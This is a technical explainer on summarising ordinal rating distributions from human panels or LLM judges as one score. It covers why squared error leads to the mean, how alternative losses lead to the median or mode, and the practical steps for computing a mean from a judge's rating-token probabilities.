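# Turning a distribution of ordinal ratings into one score: squared error, the mean, and the equal-spacing assumption

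## Rating distributions and what a single score is used for

People usually rate essays, translations and chatbot answers on a short ordered scale, most often from 1 (worst) to 5 (best). An item rarely gets just one rating. Several people may rate it and disagree, or a language model may assign some probability to each of the five points. The result is a *rating distribution*, which gives the share of raters, or the probability, at each point of the scale. Most uses require a single number, and the usual choice is the average, which is the best number to report when the penalty for an error is the square of the error. But averaging treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 4 to 5, which the scale doesn't guarantee.

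### Where the distribution comes from

*Human-Residual Steering* (Lyu, Do and Pergola, 2026) defines the distribution of human ratings as the fraction of an item's annotators who chose each rating, and notes that a finite panel gives only an estimate of how the wider population would answer. Panels are often small. GoEmotions, a collection of Reddit comments with emotion labels, has three to five annotators per comment. ChaosNLI is unusual in having 100 annotators per sentence pair, and it gives some idea of how far a smaller panel can mislead. In its two main subsets, the majority label among the 100 differed from the original majority label on 25% and 32% of the items.

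The other source is a large language model (LLM), which writes text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. Before each token, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. If the prompt calls for a rating, the next token should be a digit. Rescaling the probabilities of the digits 1 to 5 so that they add up to one gives a rating distribution from a single run of the model. Another method is to run the same prompt many times and count the answers. Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026) did this with forty answers per text in *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*.

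An *LLM judge* is an LLM prompted or trained to rate outputs. People use LLM judges mainly because human annotation is slow and expensive. According to *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026), their judgments are now used to compare models, provide rewards for training, and filter synthetic training data.

### Disagreement and uncertainty

The same rating distribution, five numbers that add up to one, can arise in different ways, and its spread means something different in each case.

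*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) uses invented examples to sort the reasons why human annotators' labels differ. Two annotators may have different standards, as when one marks "You're being ridiculous" as offensive on two occasions, the other marks it as inoffensive on both, and each stands by the answer on later review. An annotator may also make a mistake, such as marking "Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth" as true one day and false the next. Other items are so unclear that no annotator can settle on a stable answer. In *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, Plank (2022) proposed the term "human label variation" for plausible differences between labels and distinguished these from errors such as lapses of attention. Real data contain both. Chew and colleagues analysed 500 sentence pairs with four annotators each, and found that the tendency to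 depart from the consensus label varied much more from item to item than from annotator to annotator (standard deviations of 0.74 and 0.30 on a log-odds scale). Four annotators are too few to estimate the second figure precisely, but the result suggests that a more careful panel would still have disagreed about many of the same pairs.

Researchers who pool ratings into one label before looking at their spread can also misread how good an LLM judge is. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) groups items by how much the human raters agreed, then compares the judge with a held-out human rater within each group. On three software-engineering benchmarks, the best judges from the original studies performed worse overall than the held-out rater.

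Ignorance can also cause a model's spread. *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (Lail, 2026) separates disagreement within a pool of experts from a judge's ignorance of what the pool's ratings are. More labelling removes only the ignorance. The cleanest test used 500 three-sided dice with known biases. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra read a verbal description of each die and predicted the results of 100 rolls. Lail then used those predictions as the starting point for a statistical model and updated it with up to ten real rolls per die. The estimate of ignorance fell from 0.190 to 0.052, while the estimate of the dice's own randomness stayed between 0.85 and 0.87, near the true value of 0.892 (all of these are entropies, a standard measure of spread).

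An ordinary judge's digit probabilities do not come with that separation, and they also change with the prompt. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) had GPT-4o score answers with and without first writing an explanation. On one benchmark, the average standard deviation was 0.103 of the scale's length without the explanation and 0.039 with it. The answers were the same both times, so the difference can't reflect a change in how much people disagree about them.

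The evidence so far suggests that a judge's spread is a poor stand-in for human disagreement. Inoshita and colleagues measured the spread of human and model emotion labels on 2,000 Reddit comments. For four models with no training on the task, the two spreads correlated at only 0.20 to 0.24, while a much smaller model trained on that dataset reached 0.47. Emotion labels have no order, so this result bears only indirectly on a 1 to 5 scale. Lyu and colleagues provide more direct evidence from 14 benchmarks, 11 of which use ordered ratings. The unadjusted probabilities of their main judge, the small open model Qwen2.5-7B, had an average Jensen–Shannon distance of 0.565 from the human distributions, on a scale from 0 for identical distributions to about 0.83 for distributions with no overlap. Stronger judges may do better, but until somebody has checked, we can't treat a judge's 40% on rating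 5 as a forecast that 40% of people would give a 5.

### Three answers and their summaries

Suppose a chatbot has produced three answers, A, B and C, and each has a rating distribution on a 1 to 5 scale. The numbers are invented, but they could come from twenty raters per answer (for B, six 1s, one 2, four 3s, one 4 and eight 5s) or from the probabilities an LLM judge assigns to each digit.

| Answer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean | Median | Mode |
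|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0 | 3.1 | 3 | 3 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 3.2 | 3 | 5 |
| C | 0 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 3.45 | 3 | 3 |

Most raters find A middling. Many love B, nearly as many think it worthless, and few are in between. C looks like A with some of the ratings moved higher. We treat the shares as exact because, with only twenty real raters, the gap of 0.1 between the means of A and B would be well within sampling error.

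Write $p_k$ for the share at rating $k$. The *mean score*, or expected score, weights each rating number by its share and adds up the results:

$$\text{mean} = \sum_{k=1}^{5} k\,p_k .$$

For B that is 1 × 0.30 + 2 × 0.05 + 3 × 0.20 + 4 × 0.05 + 5 × 0.40 = 3.2. The *median* is the lowest rating at which the running total of shares, counted up from the lowest rating, reaches one half. B's running total goes 0.30, 0.35, 0.55, so its median is 3. The *mode* is the rating with the largest share.

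An *exceedance share* is the probability that a rating is at or above a given point. Each distribution has an exceedance share for every point of the scale, and the share for point 1 is always 1.

| Answer | 2 or above | 3 or above | 4 or above | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| C | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.10 |

Only the mean requires arithmetic on the rating numbers themselves. The median and the exceedance share require only that the ratings have an order, and the mode can be found without one.

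### Ordinal and interval scales

Whether arithmetic on the rating numbers makes sense depends on the kind of scale they form. In the standard vocabulary, which comes from the psychologist S. S. Stevens, an *ordinal scale* has points in a known order at unknown distances. Finishing places in a race, for example, show who came in ahead of whom but not by how much. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, gave the hardness of minerals as the classic example. The Mohs hardness scale is based on a scratch test, in which the harder of two minerals marks the softer one, so it shows only which is harder. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Measurement in Science* lists other tests, including Vickers's and Brinell's, that put hardness on a scale with meaningful distances and a true zero. So a scale can be ordinal even when the underlying quantity has meaningful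 distances, because the measurement procedure is too coarse to recover them.

On an *interval scale*, such as temperature in Celsius, equal differences between numbers stand for equal differences in the thing measured. The zero is a convention, but the step from 10 to 20 degrees is as large as the step from 20 to 30, and the two steps remain equal after converting to Fahrenheit (multiply by 1.8, add 32). An ordinal scale allows many more conversions, because the new numbers only have to keep the same order. For example, ratings of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 could become 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10.

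A 1 to 5 quality rating appears to be ordinal, because raters are not given a unit of quality. Stevens reserved the mean for interval scales, a rule that statisticians still dispute, but he admitted in the same paper that averaging ordinal data often leads to fruitful results.

### Four uses of the number

The right way to summarize a rating distribution depends on how the score will be used. People use single scores in at least four ways, which require the score to have different properties.

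One use of a single score is to predict the next rating. Lail treats a new label from a randomly chosen annotator as a draw from the pool's distribution, so the complete forecast is the distribution, and any single number is only a summary of it. For answer B, a forecast of 5 would be exactly right 40% of the time and wrong by four points 30% of the time. A forecast of 3.2 would never be exactly right, because no rater can give a 3.2, but it would never miss by more than 2.2 points. Choosing between them means deciding how bad a large miss is compared with a small one.

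Ranking is different because only the order of the scores matters. Ranking by mean puts C first, then B, then A. Ranking by mode puts B first and ties A and C, while ranking by median ties all three. Such ties are common in practice. Wang and colleagues tested four LLM judges on pairs of answers with known human preferences, giving half credit for ties. The mean picked the preferred answer more accurately than the mode in 92 of 120 comparisons. When the judges scored each answer separately from 1 to 9, the mode produced ties on 17% of the pairs in one benchmark for GPT-4o and 35% for the smaller Llama-3.1-8B.

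The choice of items to rank also matters. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) took 5,000 prompts with four candidate answers each and had GPT-5 score every answer from 0 to 100. Over the whole set, the scores correlated with the reference scores at 0.47, which many teams would accept. But picking the answer GPT-5 scored highest for each prompt captured only 21% of the improvement that perfect picking would have brought over random picking. Most of the overall correlation came from agreement about which prompts drew good answers in general, which doesn't help in choosing among four answers to the same prompt. Within a prompt, the correlation was 0.27. About two thirds of the pairs of answers had tied scores.

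Someone who only wants to rank answers can skip scores and have the judge compare answers in pairs. In a separate test, Landesberg found that this raised the share of the improvement captured from 21% to 61%. But direct comparison gives no absolute level, and *RealMath-Eval* (2026) treats scoring answers one at a time as important when the level matters, as in grading against a rubric.

Grading often ends in a pass or a fail. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German law, follows the convention of the German state examinations and passes an answer if the LLM judge grades it at least 4 on a scale of 0 to 18. The outcome then depends heavily on where the threshold is set, but not on how far an answer exceeds it. With a threshold of 3 on the 1 to 5 scale, 95% of raters would pass C, 90% would pass A and 65% would pass B. With a threshold of 4, B comes out ahead, with 45% against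 40% for C and 20% for A. A rule that passes any answer with a mean of at least 3 would pass all three, including B, which 35% of raters would fail.

The last use is as a reward in reinforcement learning, which scores a model's answers and trains the model to produce high-scoring answers more often. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) prompted an LLM to rate summaries from 1 ("being awful") to 10 (perfect) and used the score directly as the reward. *Judging the Judges* (2026) instead uses the whole distribution of digit probabilities to compute each judge's mean score on a 1 to 5 scale. It then averages these means across several judges, giving more weight to those whose probabilities are less spread out, and divides by 5.

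The sizes of the differences matter here as well as their order, because Landesberg notes that this kind of training is driven by differences in reward between answers to the same prompt. With a single judge, the scheme in *Judging the Judges* would give C a reward of 0.69, B 0.64 and A 0.62. Training would then slightly favour B over A, although B has 30% of its distribution on the lowest rating and A has none.

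## Why squared error asks for the mean

Answer B has a mean of 3.2, a median of 3 and a mode of 5, and each is the best number to report under some penalty for error. Statisticians call such a penalty a *loss*. It depends on the reported number $c$ and the actual rating $k$, and the *expected loss* of a report is its average loss over the rating distribution. Squared error sets the loss at $(k-c)^2$, so a two-point miss has four times the loss of a one-point miss.

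### Splitting the expected loss

Call the mean score $\mu$. The error of a report has two parts, the distance from the mean to the rating and the distance from the report to the mean:

$$k-c=(k-\mu)+(\mu-c).$$

Square both sides, weight each rating by its share $p_k$, and add up:

$$\sum_k p_k(k-c)^2=\sum_k p_k(k-\mu)^2+2(\mu-c)\sum_k p_k(k-\mu)+(\mu-c)^2 .$$

The middle term is zero, because the weighted distances above the mean exactly cancel those below it. The first term is the *variance*, a standard measure of spread. That leaves

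$$\text{expected squared loss at } c=\text{variance}+(c-\mu)^2 .$$

The variance does not depend on the report $c$. The second term is zero when $c$ equals the mean and positive otherwise, so the mean is the unique best report.

For B the variance is 0.30 × 2.2² + 0.05 × 1.2² + 0.20 × 0.2² + 0.05 × 0.8² + 0.40 × 1.8² = 2.86, which is the expected squared error of reporting the mean. The expected squared error is 2.86 + 0.2² = 2.90 for the median, 3, and 2.86 + 1.8² = 6.10 for the mode, 5. It rises slowly near the mean and steeply further out, so the median does almost as well as the mean here and the mode does much worse. If reports have to be whole numbers, then by the same formula the best report is the whole number nearest the mean, which is 3 for all three of our answers.

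Yang (2026), in *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data*, proves the identity for any set of numbers with weights that add up to one. The numbers don't have to be 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, or evenly spaced. If the five ratings are given other numbers, the best report is the mean of those numbers. The equal-spacing assumption comes from the earlier decision to measure error by subtracting one rating number from another.

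### Absolute error and exact match

Absolute error sets the cost at $|k-c|$, the plain distance. Suppose the report for B is 3, and consider raising it slightly. The error shrinks for the 45% of ratings above 3 and grows by the same amount for the other 55%, so the expected loss goes up. Lowering the report is worse, since the error then grows for 65% of the ratings and shrinks for 35%. So 3 is the best report. In general, the best report under absolute error has no more than half of the ratings on either side of it, which makes it a median. (If exactly half of the ratings lie at or below some point, every number from there up to the next rating in use does equally well.)

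This argument does not depend on how far away the ratings lie. If the raters who gave B a 5 had been able to give it a 10, the median would still be 3, but the mean would be 5.2 instead of 3.2.

Exact match costs nothing when the report equals the rating and 1 otherwise. The expected loss is then one minus the share of raters at the reported number, and the mode minimises it. The three losses rank the three reports for B differently:

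| Report for B | Squared error | Absolute error | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (median) | 2.90 | 1.50 | 0.80 |
| 3.2 (mean) | 2.86 | 1.52 | 1.00 |
| 5 (mode) | 6.10 | 1.80 | 0.60 |

*Regression-aware Inference with LLMs* (Lukasik, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2024) applies the same pairings to language models. In its example, a model rates the product review "This keybord is suitable for fast typers", giving probabilities of 0.3 to one star, 0.3 to three stars and 0.4 to five. Five stars is the most likely answer, but three stars minimizes the expected absolute error. The paper also compares the models' ordinary output with the median of 16 sampled answers on 1,500 Amazon reviews. Using the median reduced the mean absolute error from 0.495 to 0.474 for the smallest of three PaLM-2 models, but only from 0.294 to 0.291 for the largest. The paper notes that larger models sometimes spread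 their probability less, and the choice of summary matters little when nearly all the probability is on one rating.

### Learning the mean from single ratings

A model can learn to report the mean without being trained on rating distributions. Many training sets have only one score per text. In *TRACT*, for example, Chiang, Lee and Lukasik (2025) trained LLM judges on roughly 100,000 responses, each with a single score from 1 to 5.

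Suppose such a set contains twenty texts that the model cannot tell apart, and their scores are the twenty ratings of answer B. The model has to give all twenty the same output $c$. By the identity above, its total squared error on them is 20 × (2.86 + (c − 3.2)²), which is smallest at 3.2. Training reaches this value in small steps. Each text moves the output toward its own score, by an amount proportional to the distance between them, so a text with a score of 5 moves the output up and a text with a score of 1 moves it down. These movements cancel at 3.2, although no text in the set has that score.

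Real texts are rarely indistinguishable, so the model has to pool scores across similar texts. Its output approaches the *conditional mean*, the average score among texts with the same features. *DL101 Neural Network Outputs and Loss Functions* (Berzal, 2025) gives the general derivation. For a fixed input, the derivative of the expected squared loss with respect to the output is twice the difference between the output and the conditional mean, so it is zero only where the two are equal. Training on absolute error leads to the conditional median instead, which would be 3 for the twenty texts. Both results describe the best possible predictor, and a model with too little data or flexibility will only get near it. The conditional mean also depends on the source of the scores. GPT-4 supplied the scores in the *TRACT* training set, so a perfect learner would have reproduced GPT-4's average score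 rather than a human panel's.

The mean is the best report under squared error whether or not the ratings follow a bell curve. B's ratings pile up at the two ends of the scale, and its best report is still its mean, 3.2. Textbooks often justify the choice of squared error by assuming that ratings scatter around the true value in a bell curve, and Berzal shows that minimising squared error is then the same as finding the model that makes the data most probable.

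Squared error can also be used to train an LLM that outputs digit probabilities. One method, which Chiang and Lukasik's team build on, computes the mean from those probabilities and penalises its squared distance from the single score. The probabilities affect this loss only through their mean. A judge that puts 80% on rating 3 and 20% on rating 4 would therefore get the same loss on B as one that reproduced B's actual shares, because both have a mean of 3.2. A judge trained with this loss alone can predict means accurately even if its digit probabilities don't resemble any panel's ratings.

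The variance also affects how to interpret a test result. Suppose a perfect judge reports the exact mean for A, B and C, and an evaluator scores each report against one randomly chosen rater. The variances are 0.29, 2.86 and 0.55, so the judge's average squared error is 1.23. A judge that always answers 3 averages 1.32, only 7% higher. All of the first figure and most of the second come from disagreement among raters, which no judge can remove. Scoring against the average of several independent raters reduces that part, to a twentieth of its size with twenty raters, and makes the judge's own error easier to see.

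### Which losses have the mean as their best report

The statistician Tilmann Gneiting put these results into a general framework. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, deals with forecasts that consist of a single number, and calls the loss a *scoring function*, with lower scores being better. A rule that turns a distribution into a number, such as taking the mean or the median, is a *functional*. A scoring function $S$ is *consistent* for a functional $T$ if following the rule is always at least as good as reporting anything else:

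$$\mathbb{E}\,S(T(F),Y)\le \mathbb{E}\,S(c,Y)\quad\text{for every distribution } F \text{ and every report } c,$$

where $Y$ is a rating drawn from $F$. It is *strictly consistent* if every other report is worse. Squared error is strictly consistent for the mean on a rating scale, where the variance is always finite. A functional is *elicitable* if at least one strictly consistent scoring function exists for it.

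Some functionals are not elicitable. If a functional is elicitable and two distributions have the same value of it, every mixture of the two must also have that value, a requirement Gneiting credits to Kent Osband. The variance does not meet this requirement. It is zero if all raters give a 1 and zero if all give a 5, but it is 4 for an even mixture of the two panels. So no way of scoring a single reported number makes the variance the best report. *On the Indirect Elicitability of the Mode and Modal Interval* (2018) describes how to get around this by asking for two numbers, the mean of the ratings and the mean of their squares, and computing the variance from them.

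Gneiting left open whether the mode is elicitable. In *Is the mode elicitable relative to unimodal distributions?*, Heinrich-Mertsching and Fissler (2021) note that for discrete outcomes such as ratings, exact match is essentially the only loss that is strictly consistent for the mode. They prove that no such loss exists for continuous outcomes, even when the distribution has a single peak.

Many losses are consistent for the mean. A theorem that Gneiting attributes to Leonard Savage (1971) says exactly which they are, under mild smoothness conditions and with the convention that a perfect report costs nothing. They are the *Bregman functions*, which have the form

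$$S(c,k)=\varphi(k)-\varphi(c)-\varphi'(c)\,(k-c),$$

where $\varphi$ is a convex function, one whose graph curves upward or is straight, and $\varphi'$ is its slope. In a picture, draw the graph of $\varphi$ and its tangent at the report $c$. The loss is the height of the graph above the tangent at the rating $k$. Setting $\varphi(t)=t^2$ gives

$$k^2-c^2-2c(k-c)=(k-c)^2,$$

which is squared error.

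It takes one line to see why every loss of this form leads to the mean. Averaging over the ratings replaces $k$ by $\mu$ in the last term, and the result again splits in two:

$$\mathbb{E}\,S(c,Y)=\big[\mathbb{E}\,\varphi(Y)-\varphi(\mu)\big]+S(c,\mu).$$

The bracketed term does not depend on the report $c$, and $S(c,\mu)$ is smallest, at zero, when $c=\mu$, so reporting the mean minimizes the expected loss. For squared error, the bracketed term is the variance, which gives the earlier decomposition. The harder half of Savage's theorem is the converse, that every loss for which reporting the mean is always optimal belongs to this family.

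Some members of the family look quite unlike squared error. With $\varphi(t)=-\log t$, the loss is $k/c-\log(k/c)-1$, which is regularly used for forecasts of financial volatility, according to *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions* (2026). It is asymmetric: reporting 2 for a rating of 4 gives a loss of 0.31, while reporting 4 for a rating of 2 gives 0.19. The best report is still the mean. For B, the expected loss is 0.196 at the mean of 3.2, 0.198 at 3 and 0.282 at 5.

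Someone who wants the mean can therefore use Bregman functions other than squared error. But Gneiting reports Savage's finding that, apart from a constant multiplier, squared error is the only Bregman function that depends only on the difference between report and outcome. It is also the only symmetric one. Squared error is therefore the only choice if the best report should be the mean and a two-point miss should get the same penalty everywhere on the scale.

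The choice of loss within the family still matters when reports are imperfect. *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues, 2015) points out that two losses can both be consistent for the mean but rank real forecasts differently. Suppose one judge reports 2.6 for B and another reports 3.9. Squared error favours the first judge, whose expected loss is 3.22 against 3.35 for the second. The logarithmic loss favours the second judge, whose expected loss is 0.214 against 0.219 for the first. Both losses would rank a judge that reported the mean, 3.2, ahead of either.

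### An informed forecaster who loses to a constant

Gneiting uses a simulation to show what happens when the loss and the target do not match. The forecasters predict the daily value of an invented, highly volatile asset. Each value is the square of a normally distributed number whose variance changes from day to day, so most values are small and a few are very large. A "statistician" knows each day's variance and reports the true mean. An "optimist" always reports 5, and a "pessimist" always reports 0.05. Gneiting then adds "Mr. Bayes", who knows what the statistician knows but reports whichever number is best for the loss in use. The table gives average losses over 100,000 days, where relative error is the absolute error divided by the reported value.

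| Forecaster | Squared error | Absolute error | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistician | 5.07 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Optimist | 22.73 | 4.35 | 0.87 |
| Pessimist | 7.61 | 0.96 | 19.24 |
| Mr. Bayes | 5.07 | 0.86 | 0.75 |

Under squared error, the statistician does much better than the optimist and the pessimist, who each give the same forecast every day. Under absolute error, the pessimist does slightly better than the statistician, with an error of 0.96 against 0.97. The statistician correctly reports the mean, but the best report under absolute error is the median, which in this skewed distribution is only 0.455 times the mean. Mr. Bayes reports the median and has a lower absolute error than either of them. Under relative error, even the optimist does better than the statistician.

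Gneiting's example is badly skewed by design and the difference is only 0.01, but ordinary ratings can produce the same reversal. If we score two judges on A, B and C by absolute error, the one that reports each answer's exact mean has an average loss of 0.84, while the one that always answers 3 has an average loss of 0.78. All three medians are 3, so no judge can do better than always answering 3 under this loss. A leaderboard based on absolute error would therefore place a judge that cannot tell the answers apart above one that ranks them by their exact means.

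Mean absolute error is a common choice for ratings. Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026), in *Quantiles, Not Points*, use it as their main measure when they adjust LLM judges' scores to match human scores on five datasets with five-point scales. They warn that a method can achieve a low error by moving every prediction towards the middle, so they also compare the distributions of adjusted and human scores. The best method differed between the two measures. A method that relies on a few labelled examples had the lowest typical absolute error, 0.52, compared with 0.53 for their own method, which lines up the two distributions. But their method matched the distribution of human scores more closely. Points had to move an average of 0.26 along the scale to turn one distribution into the other, compared with 0.31 for the other method.

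### What the mean leaves out

Squared error has a similar weakness, since it rewards reports that are less spread out than the ratings. The ratings of A, B and C run from 1 to 5, but the best reports run only from 3.1 to 3.45. A judge that reported perfect means would therefore do badly on a test of whether its scores vary as much as the raters'.

Within a single answer, the mean loses even more information. A and B get 3.1 and 3.2, although B's variance is about ten times A's. Many other distributions would get the same report as B, such as 80% of ratings at 3 and 20% at 4, or 45% at 1 and 55% at 5. Five shares that add up to one contain four free numbers, and the mean preserves only one. The mode usually preserves less, and *TrustJudge* (2025) criticizes judges that output only their most likely score for this reason. The variance appears in the expected loss but doesn't affect the best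 report, so nobody can recover it from the report. Anyone who needs to know how much raters disagree has to ask for a second number or for the whole distribution, which needs its own scoring rule.

The missing information is irrelevant for some purposes. Lukasik and colleagues cite a result that ranking by the mean is the best rule when the penalty for putting two items in the wrong order is the difference between their ratings. Suppose one rating is drawn at random for each of A and B. If A is ranked first, a penalty applies whenever B has the higher rating, and the expected penalty is 0.825. If B is ranked first, the expected penalty is 0.725. The difference, 0.1, equals the difference between the means, and this equality holds for any two distributions. So the mean can be the right basis for a ranking even if nobody intends to predict a rating. This argument also relies on subtracting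 rating numbers, and it counts a two-point mistake as twice as bad as a one-point mistake.

Pass marks are different, because a user can't tell from the scores 3.1 and 3.2 that many more raters would fail B than A at a threshold of 3.

### Why "give your best rating" is incomplete

An instruction to give the best rating for answer B has at least three correct responses. Gneiting quotes the economists Engelberg, Manski and Williams on the same problem in forecasting. When forecasters are asked for their "best prediction" without a definition of "best", some may report a mean and others a median or a mode.

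People do seem to differ in this way. In *Testing Forecast Rationality for Measures of Central Tendency*, Dimitriadis, Patton and Schmidt (2019) tested whether forecast errors looked like those of people reporting a mean, a median or a mode. They used nearly 4,000 responses to a Federal Reserve Bank of New York survey that asked, "What do you believe your annual earnings will be in four months?" They could rule out the mean and the median but not the mode, so respondents probably gave the outcome they thought most likely. For forecasts of US economic growth by the Federal Reserve's own staff, they could rule out the median and the mode but not the mean. Failing to rule out a measure doesn't confirm that people reported it, but an experiment cited in the paper also suggests that people often report the mode. When Kröger and Pierrot (2019) asked participants to summarise a distribution in one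 number, participants chose the mode most often.

Chiang and colleagues, following earlier work by Lukasik, observe that an LLM judge usually generates text by looking for the most probable output, which implicitly minimises exact-match error. With B's probabilities, such a judge prints a 5, and its expected squared error is 6.10, more than twice that of the mean. Picking a digit at random according to those probabilities would do slightly better, at 5.72. This is twice the variance, because the rater's score and the judge's random pick each contribute the variance once.

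Gneiting recommends telling the forecaster either the loss or the target in advance. An evaluator can state the loss by saying, "We will score your answer by its squared difference from the rating of one randomly chosen rater." Alternatively, the evaluator can state the target by saying, "Report the average rating that a large panel would give," and must then use a loss that is consistent for the mean. Under either instruction, 3.2 is the right answer for B if the instruction also allows decimals.

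Gneiting describes a US Census Bureau plan to judge its population estimates by five measures of accuracy, including root mean squared error and mean absolute percentage error. No single set of estimates can be expected to minimise both, because the two measures have different best reports. The same is true of a benchmark that takes one rating per item and publishes its squared error, absolute error and exact-match accuracy. Gneiting would let participants submit a different number for each measure.

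Asking a person or model for the mean does not guarantee that they can estimate it accurately. Dimitriadis and colleagues mention an early experiment by Peterson and Miller (1964) in which participants could predict modes and medians accurately with the right incentives but had trouble estimating means. It may be safer to collect the separate ratings, or the judge's probabilities, and calculate the mean from them.

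## Computing the mean from a language model's rating probabilities

One run of an LLM judge gives the token probabilities needed to calculate its mean score. The calculation has four steps:

1. Fix the scale and the prompt. Ask for a whole number from 1 to 5 and nothing else, and use the same wording for every item.
2. At the position where the rating should appear, read the probability of each rating token.
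3. Drop all other tokens, and divide each rating's probability by the total for the five ratings, so that they add up to one.
4. Multiply each rating by its new probability and add up the results.

Suppose a judge gives a probability of 0.42 to "3", 0.46 to "4" and 0.08 to "5". The remaining 0.04 is on tokens that are not ratings, such as "The". The mean score is

$$\frac{3(0.42)+4(0.46)+5(0.08)}{0.42+0.46+0.08}=\frac{3.50}{0.96}\approx 3.65 .$$

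The judge would print a 4, its mode, although 3 was almost as likely.

Without the division in step 3, the score would be 3.50. The error grows with the probability on other tokens. If they held 0.20 and the three ratings kept the same proportions, the undivided sum would be 2.92. An answer could therefore drop in a ranking only because the judge was more likely to start its reply with a word. *TrustJudge* criticises an earlier method, G-Eval, for this flaw and recommends a softmax, which exponentiates its inputs and rescales them to add up to one. A softmax of the logarithms of the probabilities gives the same result as step 3, but the paper's formula applies it to the probabilities themselves. In our example, that would give ratings 1 and 2 a share of 16% each, although the judge assigned them no probability, and the mean would fall to 3.12.

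*TrustJudge* also asks for ratings from 1 to 100 and converts them to a 1 to 5 scale by multiplying by 4/99. This puts the scores between 0.04 and 4.04. The correct conversion for a score $s$ is $1+4(s-1)/99$. The mistake doesn't change the ranking, but it would change which scores pass a threshold of 3.

These steps give the mean of the judge's distribution, which may not be the best forecast of a human rating. For it to be the best forecast under squared error, the average human rating among items with the same digit probabilities has to equal the mean rating computed from those probabilities (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026, *JudgeMoE*).

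### Reading the right tokens

A model's vocabulary may contain several tokens for the same rating, such as "4" with and without a space in front. The probabilities of these variants should be added together before step 3. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) does the same with yes-or-no verdicts, adding up the probabilities of all the tokens that express each verdict before rescaling.

The rating also has to be at a known position. When Wang and colleagues asked open models for a rating without an explanation, they began the model's reply with text such as "Rating A:", so that the next token should be the rating. In longer replies, they looked for the requested format or, failing that, the last position where rating tokens had more than half of the probability. If they found no such position, they recorded the lowest rating, 1, so an item could be rated very poor only because the model's reply was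 badly formatted. In most applications, it is safer to treat the score as missing and report how often this happens.

Some commercial services return probabilities only for the 20 most likely tokens. All the ratings on a five-point scale will usually be among them, but those on a longer scale may not be. When Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4o for a rating from 1 to 99 without an explanation, the ratings among the top 20 tokens held only 88% of the probability on average on one benchmark. Rescaling their probabilities to sum to 1 ignores any ratings outside the top 20.

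On a scale from 1 to 10, some models write 10 as two tokens, "1" followed by "0", so the ratings 1 and 10 share a first token. Suppose the token "1" has a probability of 0.30 and that, after it, the model gives 0.90 to "0" and 0.10 to ending the answer. The rating 10 then has a probability of 0.30 × 0.90 = 0.27, and the rating 1 has only 0.03. Reading the first token alone would assign all 0.30 to 1, the worst rating. In general, the probability of a rating is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it, and the probability that the rating ends there. *JET* (2026) obtains these token probabilities without sampling, by feeding each candidate answer into the model.

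This mistake can ruin a study without producing an error message. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) used the open model Qwen2.5-72B to rate the coherence of texts from 0 to 100. A check before scoring showed that the first token was almost always a single digit. Scoring from that token would have turned an 85 into an 8, and every text would have failed the study's minimum for coherence. The researchers forced the model to print its whole rating in a fixed format, and accepted that the ratings were then round numbers.

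On a long scale, a model can favour multiples of five even when each rating is one token. When GPT-4o wrote an explanation before rating on a scale from 1 to 99, it gave an average probability of 0.036 to each multiple of five and 0.002 to each number next to one. A five-point scale avoids both this problem and the problem of ratings that take more than one token.

### Temperature

Temperature changes how concentrated a model's probabilities are. A temperature of $T$ raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to add up to one. Values below 1 favour the most likely tokens, and values above 1 flatten the distribution. In the example above, the mean is 3.65 at a temperature of 1, 3.59 at 0.7 and 3.77 at 2. As the temperature approaches zero, the mean approaches the mode, 4.

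Temperature can also change a ranking. If the distributions of our three answers are a judge's digit probabilities, their means are:

| Temperature | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.10 | 3.20 | 3.45 |
| 0.25 | 3.01 | 3.99 | 3.08 |

At a temperature of 0.25, B's 40% on rating 5 becomes 72%, and B moves from second place to first. Wang and colleagues used a temperature of 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. That is a reasonable default, but any temperature has to be the same for all items.

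Lukasik and colleagues drew sample ratings from the model and lowered the temperature afterwards, by giving the samples different weights. Suppose the samples come from a temperature of 1 and the target is 0.25. Rating $k$ then turns up in proportion to $p_k$, and giving each sample of it a weight of $p_k^3$ makes its total weight proportional to $p_k^4$, as required. In general, for samples $y_1,\dots,y_n$ drawn at temperature $T$ and a target of $T'$, the estimate is

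$$\hat\mu=\frac{\sum_i w_i\,y_i}{\sum_i w_i},\qquad w_i=p(y_i)^{\alpha},\qquad \alpha=\frac{T}{T'}-1,$$

where $p(y_i)$ is the probability with which the model drew $y_i$. The version printed in the paper also has the rating $y_i$ in the denominator, which would make every score equal to 1.

### When the probabilities are hidden

If a service doesn't return probabilities, we can run the same prompt many times and average the ratings. The average has a standard error equal to the standard deviation of the distribution divided by the square root of the number of runs. In our example the standard deviation is 0.63, so 16 runs give a standard error of 0.16, and reducing it to 0.05 takes about 160 runs. For B, whose ratings are far more spread out, it takes more than 1,100. Separating answers with similar means can therefore take many runs, and a single sampled rating is even less precise than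 a small average.

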